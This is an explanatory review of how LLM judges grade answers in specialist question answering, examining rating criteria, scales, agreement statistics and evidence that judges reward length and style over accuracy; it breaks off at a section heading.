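# Do LLM judges reward accurate answers or fluent ones? Rating criteria, scales and expert checks in specialist question answering

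## How a language model grades an answer, and what can go wrong

An LLM judge (or "judge") is a large language model that grades answers to questions. The user gives it a prompt containing a question, an answer from another model or a person (the candidate answer) and grading instructions. The judge returns a number, a label or a choice between two answers, usually with a short explanation. Researchers use these grades to measure how well models perform, train models and label data. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* that there are thousands of papers on LLM judges.

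In medicine, law and finance, people need to know whether an answer is right. An LLM judge may give high marks to a wrong answer that is well organised and detailed.

### Why a model does the grading

A computer can mark a multiple-choice test by comparing letters, but specialist questions rarely come in that form. For *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) had financial professionals write 160 questions with reference answers. One question is about the treatment of short-term or low-value leased assets under the accounting standard IFRS 16. The professionals' answer begins with a simplified treatment for leases of 12 months or less. A correct answer could phrase that in many ways, and no fixed string would match them all.

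The older automatic measures BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR, which come from research on translation and summarising, score a text by the words and short phrases it shares with a reference answer supplied by the developer. In the lease question, a wrong answer that puts the limit at 24 months shares almost every word with the professionals' version, while a correct answer that says "a year at most" shares fewer. *LLaVA-Med* (2023), which presents a chatbot for biomedical images, uses a still simpler count. On three benchmarks, it scores answers to open questions by the share of the reference answer's words that they contain. This score cannot penalise anything false that an answer adds.

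Krumdick and colleagues tested LLM judges and word-overlap measures on pairs of responses, one marked correct by experts and the other marked incorrect. The task was to pick the correct one. Every judge given a human-written reference answer beat the best word-overlap measure. Without a reference, some judges did no better than the word-overlap measures.

Crowd workers, hired online by the task, are fairly cheap and can read for meaning, but they check very little. In *Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2023), 377 of them compared answers to 40 everyday questions, after GPT-4 had written known faults into some of the answers. One answer with major errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day against stress. The study reports the results as Elo ratings, where a lead of 100 points means an expected win rate of about 64%. Based on the crowd workers' votes, correct answers of about 100 words were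 rated 1091 and answers of the same length with about three major factual errors 1025, which gives the correct answers an expected win rate of only 59%. Based on the votes of twenty annotators with at least a master's degree, the ratings were 1162 and 892, an expected win rate of about 83%. Crowd workers who do this poorly on everyday questions are unlikely to catch a wrong drug dose or a repealed statute.

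Specialists would catch more errors, but they cost far more than an LLM judge. In *No Free Labels*, professionals spent about an hour writing, cleaning and verifying each question and answer, not counting the time needed to mark 1,200 model responses three times each. *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) put the cost of 80 comparisons at $30 for one human annotator and $2 for GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model.

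### Three ways to ask for a grade

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes three ways to present an answer to a judge, and most later work uses one of them or a mixture. The prompts below show the basic form of each.

In single-answer rating the judge receives one answer and gives it a number or a label:

> Here are a question about lease accounting and an answer to it. Rate the answer from 1 to 10.

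With this method, a developer who wants to compare ten models needs only ten grades per question. The scale is the weak point. The prompt doesn't define the difference between a 7 and an 8, and Zheng and colleagues warn that absolute scores are likely to shift when the developer changes the judge model.

In pairwise comparison the judge chooses between two answers to the same question:

> Here are a question and two answers, A and B. Reply A or B for the better answer, or C for a tie.

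Small differences show up more readily when the judge compares two answers directly. But comparing ten models this way means judging 45 pairs, and the order of the answers can change the verdict. When Wang and colleagues swapped the order of answers from two chatbots, Vicuna-13B and ChatGPT, GPT-4 changed its verdict on 37 of 80 questions. A common remedy is to run each pair in both orders and count contradictory verdicts as a tie. Even then, the better of the two answers may still be wrong, which matters a good deal in specialist work.

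The third set-up adds a reference answer:

> Here are a question, an accountant's answer to it, and a candidate answer. Does the candidate answer agree with the accountant's? Reply correct or incorrect.

Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 a reference answer when it judged maths and reasoning questions. In a very small test, this cut the number of wrong answers it accepted from 14 in 20 to 3 in 20. In *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public-law exam cases, the judge takes the role of a university examiner and grades how closely an essay matches the model solution, with emphasis on correctness, completeness and legal argument.

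A developer can add a reference answer to either of the other two formats. Grading from the question and the candidate answer alone is called reference-free judging. An outsider cannot always tell whether the judge had a reference answer. For example, the grading prompt of *LLMEval-Med* (2025), a clinical benchmark, has slots for a reference answer and a checklist but includes a warning to the judge that both may be empty.

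### Where the four criteria came from

One widely copied list of criteria for LLM judges comes from a blog post. In March 2023 the Vicuna Team (2023), a group from five universities, released the chatbot Vicuna-13B and used GPT-4 to compare it quickly with ChatGPT and a few other systems. GPT-4 generated 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories, and then rated the chatbots' answers in pairs. The prompt, which Wang and colleagues reprint, includes the sentence "Please rate the helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, level of details of their responses." GPT-4 gave each answer one overall score from 1 to 10. Vicuna's scores added up to 638 and ChatGPT's to 693, which the post reported as more than 90% of ChatGPT's quality.

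In a footnote to the 90% figure, the team called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific". They also acknowledged in the post that GPT-4 was not very good at judging coding and maths questions, which arguably have the most clearly right or wrong answers.

The prompt neither defines the four criteria nor ranks them. A judge could give an 8 both to an accurate but thin answer and to a rich one that contains a false statement. Longer answers tend to be more detailed and are often more helpful. In Wu and Aji's test of this wording, GPT-4 rated answers with several minor factual errors above short correct ones.

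Other researchers soon reused the wording. *QLoRA* (2023), a paper on fine-tuning large models with little memory, adopted Vicuna's questions and scoring protocol within two months, though it reported wide margins of uncertainty and suggested that an 8 out of 10 might mean different things on different questions. *JudgeLM* (2023) put the same sentence into the templates for its own fine-tuned judges. Zheng and colleagues, whose paper grew out of the Vicuna post, expanded the list to helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. Their prompt for pairwise comparison also tells the judge to ignore the length of the answers, which seems at odds with rewarding depth and level of detail. For maths and reasoning, they replaced the list with just correctness and helpfulness.

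*LLaVA-Med* applied the four criteria to medicine. It aimed to have GPT-4 "quantify the correctness" of a chatbot's answers to 193 questions about 50 biomedical images. GPT-4 worked from text alone, so it first wrote its own answer to each question using the image's caption and sentences from the source article. It then judged both answers on helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail, and gave each a single overall score from 1 to 10. The best version of the chatbot earned 50.2% of the score GPT-4 gave its own answers.

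This means that the chatbot's overall scores came to about half of those GPT-4 gave its own answers, though the word "correctness" could suggest that half of the chatbot's answers were right. The caption gave GPT-4 something to check the facts against, which the Vicuna prompt did not, but we can't tell from the final score how much that check affected it.

The same sentence has also shaped training data. *STLLaVA-Med* (2024) used a later version of GPT-4 to score two answers to a question about a medical image on the four criteria. The higher-scoring answer became the preferred training example and the other the rejected one, so any bias toward detail in the judge would pass to the model trained on them.

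Some developers have tried removing level of detail from the judging criteria. *Natural Language Embedded Programs for Hybrid Language Symbolic Reasoning* (2023) scored the Vicuna questions once with that criterion and once without it. The prompt for Arena-Hard Auto, a general benchmark, favours answers that are "helpful, relevant, and concise" (reprinted in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, 2025). Specialist work still uses prompts that combine several criteria. *Med-RewardBench* (2025) lists accuracy alongside relevance, comprehensiveness and creativity in a prompt for comparing medical answers. As late as November 2026, *Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis* (Wang, Lu and colleagues) describes a judge for general, medical and legal answers that gives a single score from 1 to 10 for fluency, factual accuracy, coherence, domain depth and safety together. The paper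 pairs this with a second score for one named criterion, and points out that a preference alone doesn't show whether an answer was chosen for better citations, clearer prose or simply its length.

### What the 80% figure measured

Researchers still cite Zheng and colleagues as evidence that LLM judges agree with people. Their benchmark, MT-Bench, has 80 two-turn questions, ranging from algebra to a travel blog post about Hawaii. Six models answered the questions, and GPT-4 and 58 people compared the answers in pairs. The people were mostly graduate students, whom Zheng and colleagues counted as experts. On the first-turn questions, GPT-4 agreed with the human votes 85% of the time, and the humans agreed with one another 81% of the time. The abstract's claim of over 80% agreement, the same level as between humans, is based on these results.

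The 85% figure rests on 859 votes and excludes ties and verdicts that changed with the order of the answers. When these are included, there are 1,343 votes and agreement falls to 66%, or to 60% if GPT-4 scores each answer on its own. Random choice would give 33%. Agreement between humans also falls, to 63%. GPT-4 was therefore still about as good as another student at predicting a student's choice, which was a considerable result in 2023.

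This result measured preference, however. The labellers voted for the answer they thought better, and no specialist had first established which answers were correct. The paper presents MT-Bench as a test of human preference and acknowledges that it combines accuracy, relevance and creativity into a single metric. Where a labeller had disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed that person GPT-4's reasoning. Labellers found it reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. GPT-4 may have noticed things they had missed, or its fluent explanations may simply have persuaded them. Only an independent check of the facts could distinguish these possibilities, and the study did not include one.

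### A repeatable grade and a correct one

In measurement theory, which comes from the social sciences, a judge is reliable if it gives the same grade when someone repeats the test, and valid if the grade reflects what it is meant to measure. Chehbouni and colleagues link reliability to random error and validity to systematic error, and they find that research on judges has concentrated on reliability. Repeating the test does not reduce systematic error, because a judge that adds two points for every bulleted list will add them again on the next run.

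Papers can easily confuse consistency with accuracy. *LLaVA-Med* calls GPT-4 "a consistent and reliable evaluation tool" right after results that include no clinician's grades. Zheng and colleagues were more careful. With worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both answer orders for 77.5% of pairs, up from 65%. But they noted that high consistency may not imply high accuracy, and kept the prompt without examples as their default.

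Agreement between several judges has the same limit. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) compares three recent models with human examiners on essays from the Thai bar exam. On one answer the models gave 5.5, 6 and 5.5, while the examiners gave 1, 7 and 8. The examiner who gave 1 did so because the candidate had left out Section 1023/1, the decisive provision. Two of the models, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT-5.4 Pro, identified the same omission but still placed the answer in the tier for a correct conclusion with acceptable reasoning. Neither the models' close agreement nor the examiners' scores settle whether the omission justified a mark of 1. When experts differ this much, a judge's rate of agreement with them means little without knowing how much the experts agree with each other.

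### Counting a judge's mistakes

Suppose that specialists mark 100 answers and find 60 correct and 40 wrong. A judge then passes or fails the same 100 answers, with this result:

| | Experts: correct | Experts: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 57 | 16 | 73 |
| Judge fails | 3 | 24 | 27 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The judge and the experts agree on 57 + 24 answers, or 81%. Some of that agreement is due to chance. A judge that passed 73 answers at random would agree with the experts on an average of 0.73 × 0.60 + 0.27 × 0.40 = 0.546 of all answers. Cohen's kappa subtracts this chance agreement from the observed agreement and divides the result by the maximum possible improvement over chance, which gives (0.81 − 0.546) / (1 − 0.546), or about 0.58. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A judge that passed every answer would agree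 with these experts 60% of the time but have a kappa of 0.

Two more rates are needed to separate passing wrong answers from failing correct ones, because neither number distinguishes these mistakes. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that the judge passes, here 16 of 40, or 40%. The false rejection rate is the share of correct answers that it fails, here 3 of 60, or 5%. The judge has this high false acceptance rate despite 81% agreement, which is close to the figure in the MT-Bench abstract. The false acceptance rate differs from the share of passed answers that are wrong, which is 16 of 73, or 22%, here and would rise if the models under test made more errors.

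A real judge can instead be too strict. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal questions about statutes, reports 88.3% agreement between a judge and human raters on answers from GPT-4o. The judge and the raters both marked 61.2% of the answers correct and 27.1% incorrect. The judge passed 0.9% that the raters failed, and failed 10.8% that the raters passed. By the arithmetic above, kappa is about 0.74, false acceptance about 3% and false rejection 15%. This judge tended to fail answers that were factually consistent but underspecified. The raters were two of the researchers, who worked from the official answers and the relevant legal documents, so the comparison depends more on careful reading than on legal expertise.

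Kappa can also be low when the raw agreement rate looks tolerable. In their 2023 experiment, Wang and colleagues themselves graded answers to the 80 Vicuna questions, using the same four criteria. GPT-4 with the original prompt matched their majority verdict of win, tie or lose 52.7% of the time, for a kappa of 0.24. The three human graders averaged 71.7% agreement with the majority and a kappa of 0.54, though each grader's own vote counted towards that majority.

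To rank models, researchers usually report a rank correlation, such as Spearman's. It compares two orderings of the same items and runs from 1 for identical order, through 0 for no relation, to −1 for exact reversal. *QLoRA* reports a Spearman correlation of 0.55 between GPT-4's and crowd workers' rankings of the chatbots, but weaker agreement on individual examples, with a Fleiss kappa (a version of kappa for several graders) of 0.25. Mistakes that affect all models equally don't change the ranking, so a judge can rank models well and still have a high false acceptance rate.

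## What a single overall score rewards

Suppose a judge grades two answers to the lease question above. One says, correctly, that the simplified treatment covers leases of 12 months or less, and stops there. The other gives several well-organised paragraphs with examples, but puts the limit at 24 months. With the four Vicuna criteria, the judge might score them like this (the numbers are invented):

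| | Helpfulness | Relevance | Accuracy | Level of detail | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and correct | 7 | 9 | 10 | 3 | 7.25 |
| Long and wrong | 8 | 9 | 4 | 10 | 7.75 |

The wrong answer has the higher average across the four criteria. If the developer removes level of detail from the list, the correct answer averages 8.7 and the wrong one 7. The judge marked the wrong answer down for the false limit in both cases, but with four criteria, the extra detail more than made up for the loss.

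Most judges read the list of criteria and then write one number or pick one answer without calculating an average, so the weight of each criterion stays hidden. Researchers estimate the weights in two ways. They plant known faults in answers and record which faults count most against an answer, or they ask the judge for a separate verdict on each criterion and check which one best predicts the overall verdict.

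### Twelve kinds of answer to the same questions

Wu and Aji used the Vicuna wording to judge answers with deliberate faults. They kept 40 of the 80 Vicuna questions, on general topics, knowledge, common sense and hypothetical situations, and dropped those on maths, coding, estimation, role-play and writing. GPT-4 then wrote six kinds of answer to each question, each at about 100 words and again at about 50, making twelve answers per question. One kind was correct and well written. Three contained factual errors, with either one minor error, about three minor errors or about three major ones. The other two were factually correct but written as if by someone learning English, with either two or three small language mistakes or at least five serious grammar mistakes. The researchers read all the answers and edited those that lacked the intended faults.

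Twelve kinds make 66 pairs. With 40 questions and both orders of presentation, that gives 5,280 comparisons. GPT-4, Claude-1 (an early Anthropic model) and the crowd workers judged the full set. The twenty annotators with master's degrees, whom the study calls experts, judged a sample of 200. The prompt for the two models ended with a choice of one answer or a tie. These are the Elo ratings for seven of the twelve kinds, in the order of GPT-4's preference:

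| Kind of answer (about 100 words unless marked) | GPT-4 | Claude-1 | Experts | Crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1482 | 1320 | 1162 | 1091 |
| One minor factual error | 1415 | 1265 | 1137 | 1074 |
| Correct, small language mistakes | 1213 | 1126 | 1138 | 1041 |
| Several minor factual errors | 1206 | 1182 | 1024 | 1032 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 1096 | 1052 | 1029 | 970 |
| Several major factual errors | 861 | 979 | 892 | 1025 |
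| Correct, serious grammar mistakes | 771 | 904 | 1108 | 1015 |

The other five kinds are the 50-word versions of the faulty answers. All four groups of graders rated every short version below its longer counterpart.

When answers were equal in length and language quality, GPT-4's ratings fell at each step from no errors to several major ones. But GPT-4 rated some inaccurate answers above correct ones that were short or ungrammatical. A kind of answer rated d points above another has an expected win rate of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) against it. Answers with several minor errors were rated 110 points above short correct ones, which gives an expected win rate of about 65%. For longer answers with a single minor error, the figure is 86%. Answers with major factual errors were rated above correct answers in bad grammar, by 861 to 771.

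The experts reversed that last preference. They rated the ungrammatical but correct answers at 1108 and the answers with major errors at 892, which gives the correct answers an expected win rate of 78% against the others. They rated answers with several minor errors and short correct answers almost equally, at 1024 and 1029. Each kind of answer appeared in only about 33 of their 200 comparisons, so a five-point gap is too small to be meaningful. Like GPT-4, the experts showed some preference for length, rating longer answers with one minor error above short correct ones. Because they had no special knowledge of the questions' subjects, their ratings reflect what careful, well-educated readers prefer and don't measure accuracy directly, though they were closer to it than GPT-4's.

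On individual comparisons, GPT-4 and the experts barely agreed beyond chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.09. GPT-4 and Claude-1 agreed more, with a kappa of 0.51, so agreement between LLM judges was again a poor guide to agreement with people.

### Why "level of detail" brings in length

A judge told to reward detail will tend to favour longer answers, and Wu and Aji say they expected this from the wording of the instruction. The criterion doesn't require the details to be true. An answer about stress that names a fictitious meditation teacher is more detailed than one that just recommends meditation.

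Wu and Aji also read GPT-4's explanations for its choices. In some cases it pointed out factual errors and still preferred an answer with several major errors to the short correct one. Better fact-checking would not have changed those verdicts, because the judge had already found the errors but gave them too little weight.

The four criteria can't explain everything in the table, however. The prompt doesn't mention grammar, yet GPT-4 penalized serious grammar mistakes more than major factual errors. Poor grammar arguably makes an answer less helpful, but GPT-4 was still applying a standard that the developer had not written down. Deleting "level of detail" from a prompt may therefore not be enough to make accuracy the deciding factor.

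### Asking about accuracy, helpfulness and language apart

Wu and Aji then had GPT-4 judge the same pairs on three criteria, using a separate prompt for each. Accuracy covered factual correctness and logical consistency. Helpfulness covered relevance and whether the answer addressed the question, "taking into account the depth of the response given". Language covered clarity, coherence, grammar, syntax and tone. The table compares GPT-4's ratings on each criterion with its ratings from the original prompt.

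| Kind of answer | Original prompt | Accuracy | Helpfulness | Language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1482 | 1200 | 1384 | 1415 |
| Several minor factual errors | 1206 | 993 | 1248 | 1200 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 1096 | 1158 | 1009 | 1199 |
| Several major factual errors | 861 | 794 | 926 | 995 |
| Correct, serious grammar mistakes | 771 | 1018 | 908 | 560 |

Each rating is relative to the other kinds of answer in the same column, so the order within a column matters more than the numbers across a row. On accuracy, the short correct answer rose to second place among these five, and the answer with major errors fell to last. The model and the answers were the same as before, so GPT-4 could already rank the answers by their facts, at least roughly, but its single verdict didn't show this.

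Helpfulness ratings still favoured longer answers with several minor errors over short correct ones. GPT-4 rated the former at 1248 and the latter at 1009, which gives the answer with errors an expected win rate of 80%. A single minor error made almost no difference, with a rating of 1378 against 1384 for a fully correct answer of the same length. The experts also rated the answer with several minor errors as more helpful than the short correct one, at 1069 against 979. The definition of helpfulness explicitly includes depth, so both GPT-4 and the experts were applying it as written.

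GPT-4's overall ratings under the original prompt matched its helpfulness ratings much more closely than its accuracy ratings. When all twelve kinds of answer are ranked by their published ratings, the ranking from the original prompt has a Spearman correlation of 0.97 with the ranking for helpfulness, 0.94 with the one for language, and only 0.68 with the one for accuracy. Accuracy was one of four named criteria, but GPT-4 would have ranked the answers in much the same order if it had considered only how helpful they seemed.

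Even when crowd workers rated accuracy separately, they scored short answers with major errors about the same as short correct ones (955 and 963). GPT-4 didn't keep the criteria fully separate either. Even with separate prompts, serious grammar mistakes lowered a correct answer's accuracy rating by 182 points. When GPT-4 gave all three verdicts in a single reply, its accuracy rating for a longer answer with one minor error (1221) rose above that for a short correct answer (1146). Wu and Aji therefore chose separate prompts for their main results.

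### Style and the overall verdict

In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) tested whether a judge given a more careful prompt still weights some criteria more than others without being told to. They used Arena-Hard Auto, in which a judge compares a model's answers to 500 questions with those of a fixed baseline, an early version of GPT-4. The model's score is its win rate. They replaced the usual prompt with one that defines five criteria: correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. The judge gives a verdict on each criterion and then an overall verdict. They also instructed the judge not to mix criteria or favour longer responses.

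Four judges took part: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each one, the researchers compared the models' scores on every criterion with their overall scores. They used Pearson's correlation, which is 1 when two sets of numbers lie on a rising straight line and 0 when they have no linear relation. The averages over the four judges were:

| Criterion | Correlation with the overall score |
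|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

Style predicts the overall score almost perfectly and conciseness hardly at all, although the prompt lists both without ranking them. Correctness also has a high correlation with the overall score, at 0.881, so the judges did not ignore it. But the figures compare whole models, and models that write well are often more accurate too. In a separate analysis of 12,000 judgments by GPT-4o, Feuer and colleagues found that scores for correctness, completeness and style largely rose and fell together. A judge that forms one general impression and records it under several headings would produce this pattern. The correlations alone can't show that style caused the verdicts.

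Planting faults in answers gives better evidence of what causes a score to change. The researchers took the answers of their top-scoring model, a fine-tuned version of the small open model Llama 3 8B, and altered all of them in one way at a time. For the "wrong" version, they changed one important fact in each answer by hand, for example by replacing "always" with "never". GPT-4o mini, which was also the judge, rewrote the answers for the other versions with as few different words as possible, as concisely as possible, or in a rude and sarcastic tone. The Llama model's score dropped by 13% with wrong facts, 8% with the limited vocabulary, 63% with concise answers and 96% with sarcastic ones.

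These percentages are less comparable than they look. In the published example, a long answer about building a chatbot, the planted error reverses one sentence about formatting data, while the sarcasm runs through every section. The concise version also lost some content. GPT-4o mini was instructed to keep the core meaning but remove "helpful tips and commentary", and in the example it dropped one of the recommended software libraries. Part of the 63% may therefore be a fair penalty for a less complete answer. The 13% is striking even without the comparison, because a model with an important false statement planted in every answer kept 87% of its score.

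Some signs of polish lowered the score. Feuer and colleagues added references to a model's answers in two ways. Listing genuine but loosely related sources at the end lowered the scores by 49%, and spreading them through the text in a formal citation style instead lowered the scores by 48%. The judge's output often described the citations as unnecessary.

The choice of judge matters beyond the leaderboard, because developers train models to win such comparisons. Preference optimisation, a training stage in which a model learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, raised the top-scoring model's Arena-Hard score from 18.0 to 40.8. Over the same stage, its average on tests of knowledge and reasoning with fixed correct answers fell from 23.6 to 21.8. A developer looking only at the judge's score would have missed this slight loss of accuracy.

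Feuer and colleagues also replaced the benchmark's mostly technical questions with questions from popular internet forums, including one where historians answer the public. The ranking of the models hardly changed. They take this as a sign that the scores depend only modestly on subject knowledge, which they say could be a problem in fields such as science, medicine and law. This evidence is indirect, because a model that is better at one subject is often better at others.

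The study covers one benchmark and a small group of models, most of them versions of Llama 3 8B. The researchers warn against treating the results as evidence that all benchmarks with LLM judges share a particular bias. They also note that a language model made most of the planted changes, rather than human annotators.

### What newer judges give weight to

Developers have since replaced all the judges in these two studies with stronger models. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent study of the question, suggests the opposite about correctness. It collected 50,013 pairs of answers from 17 public datasets and had 21 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, judge them. The models ranged from the tiny Qwen3.5-0.8B to the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi-K3. Each judge chose an overall winner and, in separate prompts, compared the two answers on 87 attributes,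 such as factual accuracy, detail level, warmth and formatting. The judge made each of these comparisons twice, once with the answers in each order, and the researchers kept only those where it chose the same answer both times.

They then fitted a formula that predicts each judge's overall choice from its own attribute comparisons:

> Probability of choosing A = σ(b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₈₇d₈₇)

Each d is +1 if the judge finds more of that attribute in answer A, −1 if it finds more in answer B, and 0 if it gives no consistent verdict. The function σ turns the total into a probability, and b allows for a general leaning towards A or B. The weight w measures how strongly an attribute is associated with the judge's overall choice when the other attributes stay the same. To compare judges, the researchers divided the size of each weight by the average size of that judge's 87 weights, so an attribute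 of average importance has a value of 1. The table gives the averages for all 21 judges and how often two judges agreed about an attribute when they had chosen different overall winners.

| Attribute | Importance | Agreement between judges who chose different winners |
|---|---|---|
| Final-answer correctness | 3.94 | 66% |
| Factual accuracy | 1.15 | 64% |
| Verbosity | 0.80 | 93% |
| Detail level | 0.65 | 93% |
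| Formatting | 0.41 | 85% |

Only harmfulness had more weight than final-answer correctness, which had about six times the weight of detail level and more than nine times that of formatting. These judges therefore did not simply reward the longer or better-formatted answer. The formula may have split the effect of detail among the inventory's ten overlapping information attributes, such as depth, breadth and completeness. But the inventory also includes eleven correctness attributes, and their average importance is 1.61, compared with 0.63 for the information group.

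The second column shows a remaining problem. The formula uses the judge's own opinion of which answer is more correct, and that opinion may be wrong. When two judges picked different winners, they agreed on which answer was more verbose or more detailed 93% of the time. They agreed on which had the more correct final answer only 66% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In most such cases, at least one of them did not judge correctness consistently. A judge can therefore give accuracy a lot of weight and still reward a wrong answer, because correctness is often harder to assess than length.

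Averages also hide differences between judges. When Cao and colleagues modelled each judge's choices using the same set of attribute comparisons, Gemma-3-27B gave empathy more weight than correctness, while Mistral-Small-24B gave its largest positive weight to formatting. When 19 judges compared two home-workout plans, all of them found plan B more specific, and all 18 with a consistent view found plan A more insightful, but eight chose A overall and eleven chose B.

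Naming the right criteria in the prompt gave the researchers only loose control over these weights, since the judge still decides how much each criterion counts when they conflict. For each of four judges, they picked the six attributes that best predicted the preferred answers in a dataset and listed them as a rubric. With Qwen3.5-4B, agreement with the datasets' own labels rose from 63.8% to 66.8%, but the judge's fitted weights moved slightly away from the target weights. Agreement was 68.6% when the researchers instead calculated the verdict from the judge's comparisons on the same six attributes, using weights fitted to the labels.

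The study has no judges from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google's Gemini family, and its questions are mostly general ones. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) covers some of the missing models. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs in which one answer is objectively correct and the other is not, Cohen's kappa was 0.31 for GPT-4o, 0.61 for the newer GPT-5.4 and 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 4.6 reached only 0.49 on MT-Bench, where human preferences set the standard. Bias towards longer answers was very small on MT-Bench, with all 21 judges in that test scoring below 0.011 on the paper's measure of verbosity bias. GPT-4's strong preference for longer answers in 2023 may therefore have been partly a weakness of that generation of models.

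Formatting seems to have remained a problem for longer. *Judging the Judges* (2026) gave five judges pairs of answers with identical content, one in plain prose and the other in Markdown, which adds headings, bold type and bulleted lists. Two Google models, a Claude model and a Llama model strongly preferred the Markdown version, while GPT-4o was closer to neutral. On a sample of 30 pairs, two human annotators chose Markdown 57% of the time on average, compared with 73% to 97% for the four judges. Better readability could justify a mild preference for Markdown, but hardly one this strong. Because the content of each pair was the same, the test doesn't measure how often judges would prefer a formatted wrong answer to a plain correct one.

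*Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) finds a similar weakness in judges of research ideas. Changing only an idea's presentation affected its clarity scores most, which is reasonable, but it affected feasibility scores second most, and feasibility shouldn't depend on wording. On the study's measure of sensitivity to substance, four general-purpose judges averaged 0.504, and a system trained to separate style from content reached 0.759. Research ideas have no reference answer, so judges may rely on presentation more than they would with a question about a drug dose.

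The newer results are compatible with the older ones if judges give accuracy more weight when they are better able to detect it. A strong judge that can work out the correct answer will often score mainly on correctness. When it can't reliably answer a specialist question, it relies more on completeness, organisation and tone. None of the experiments in this part compares a long, flawed answer with a short, correct one in medicine or law, so this explanation remains an inference until newer tests with planted errors are taken into account.

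### When detail deserves credit

Removing every reward for detail would create a different problem. The lease question asks about both short-term and low-value assets, so an answer that gives only the 12-month limit is accurate but covers half the question. In medicine, an answer that names the right drug without mentioning a dangerous interaction could do harm even if every word is true. An LLM judge should mark both answers down, as a specialist would.

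Wu and Aji's experts support this view. When both answers were correct, they preferred the 100-word answer to the 50-word one, by 1162 to 1029. Cao and colleagues tested this more broadly by measuring how often the answer with more of an attribute was also the one that the datasets marked as better. The typical figure was 79% for final-answer correctness, 71% for completeness, 64% for detail level and 59% for verbosity. Many of the datasets' labels record human or AI preferences and may contain the same bias towards length. Even so, the drop from completeness to verbosity suggests that a complete answer is worth more than one that merely has more words.

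How often the longer answer is preferred also depends on the dataset. The more verbose answer was preferred 79% of the time in Nectar, a dataset labelled by AI preferences, but only 27% of the time in PPE Best-of-K, whose labels come from a benchmark. Cao and colleagues point out that such differences partly reflect how each dataset paired its answers. A judge that consistently favoured longer answers would score well on Nectar and poorly on PPE Best-of-K without any change in its ability to recognise a correct answer.

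A developer can reward useful detail with a more precise question, such as "Does the answer cover everything the question asks, including any exceptions that would change what the reader should do?" This gives no credit for an extra paragraph of background, but it doesn't check whether the exceptions are real. Each added statement could also be wrong, so a question about completeness can only supplement a question about accuracy.

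### Criteria that leave accuracy out

Some prompts for grading answers don't mention accuracy. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro, 2026) uses four open-weight judges to grade texts in 27 languages. Its rubric for question answering lists relevance, completeness and passage grounding (whether the supplied passage supports the answer). One of the datasets, AfriQA, has no passages, so only relevance and completeness remain. The judge gives a score for each criterion and an overall score from 1 to 5. An answer to "When did the country become independent?" that gives a full date in the wrong year is relevant and complete, so the rubric doesn't require the judge to lower its score.

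The omission did little harm in that study, because the researchers wanted to know how much scores vary with the judge and the style of prompt, and the question-answering responses they graded were human-written references. Their rubric for maths does include correctness. The omission becomes dangerous when another developer copies the question-answering rubric to grade a model's answers. Passage grounding would catch many errors if the passage itself is correct and up to date, but relevance and completeness alone would not.

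Other researchers leave accuracy out of one prompt because they measure it in another. *TrustJudge* (2025) defines helpfulness by relevance to the user's needs, depth of insight, practical utility, clarity and effectiveness. It uses a separate prompt to compare two answers for factual accuracy, with an instruction not to let their length influence the decision. This works as long as researchers report both results together, because a confident, practical answer with a false central claim can score very well on helpfulness alone.

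The definition of "helpful" varies from prompt to prompt, and not every definition includes accuracy. The original Arena-Hard prompt, which Feuer and colleagues reprint, defines a helpful answer as one that "correctly responds to the prompt or follows the instructions", and it includes an earlier instruction to identify and correct any mistakes. Accuracy is therefore part of helpfulness there, although the list of criteria (helpful, relevant and concise) doesn't name it. Wu and Aji's definition of helpfulness includes depth but not correctness. Two studies could therefore report the same helpfulness score even if only one judge had been instructed to consider whether the answer was true.

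*Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) openly excludes accuracy from its fluency comparison. The prompt lists what the judge must disregard, including factual accuracy, helpfulness and length, with the explanation that "a factually wrong sentence can still be fluent if it reads smoothly". The judge is told to declare a tie when both answers are equally fluent, even if one is more accurate.

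## Scoring accuracy as a separate criterion

A developer who doesn't trust a single overall score can ask the judge for an accuracy score as well. This usually means listing several criteria in one prompt and requesting a score for each. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), a paper on testing applications built on language models, recommends a prompt that has the judge score two answers from 1 to 5 on accuracy, completeness, clarity and conciseness, briefly justify each score, and then pick a winner.

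The judge's accuracy score may also reflect other qualities. An answer to the lease question that gives the wrong 24-month limit in tidy paragraphs might get a 5 on all four criteria because it looks competent. In measurement theory, a score has discriminant validity if it measures one quality without also picking up others. Chehbouni and colleagues doubt that LLM judges' scores have this property, because the judges often conflate criteria such as fluency and relevance. In Wu and Aji's study, for example, separate prompts brought GPT-4's ratings closer to the facts, but bad grammar still lowered the accuracy ratings of correct answers.

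### Five criteria, one impression

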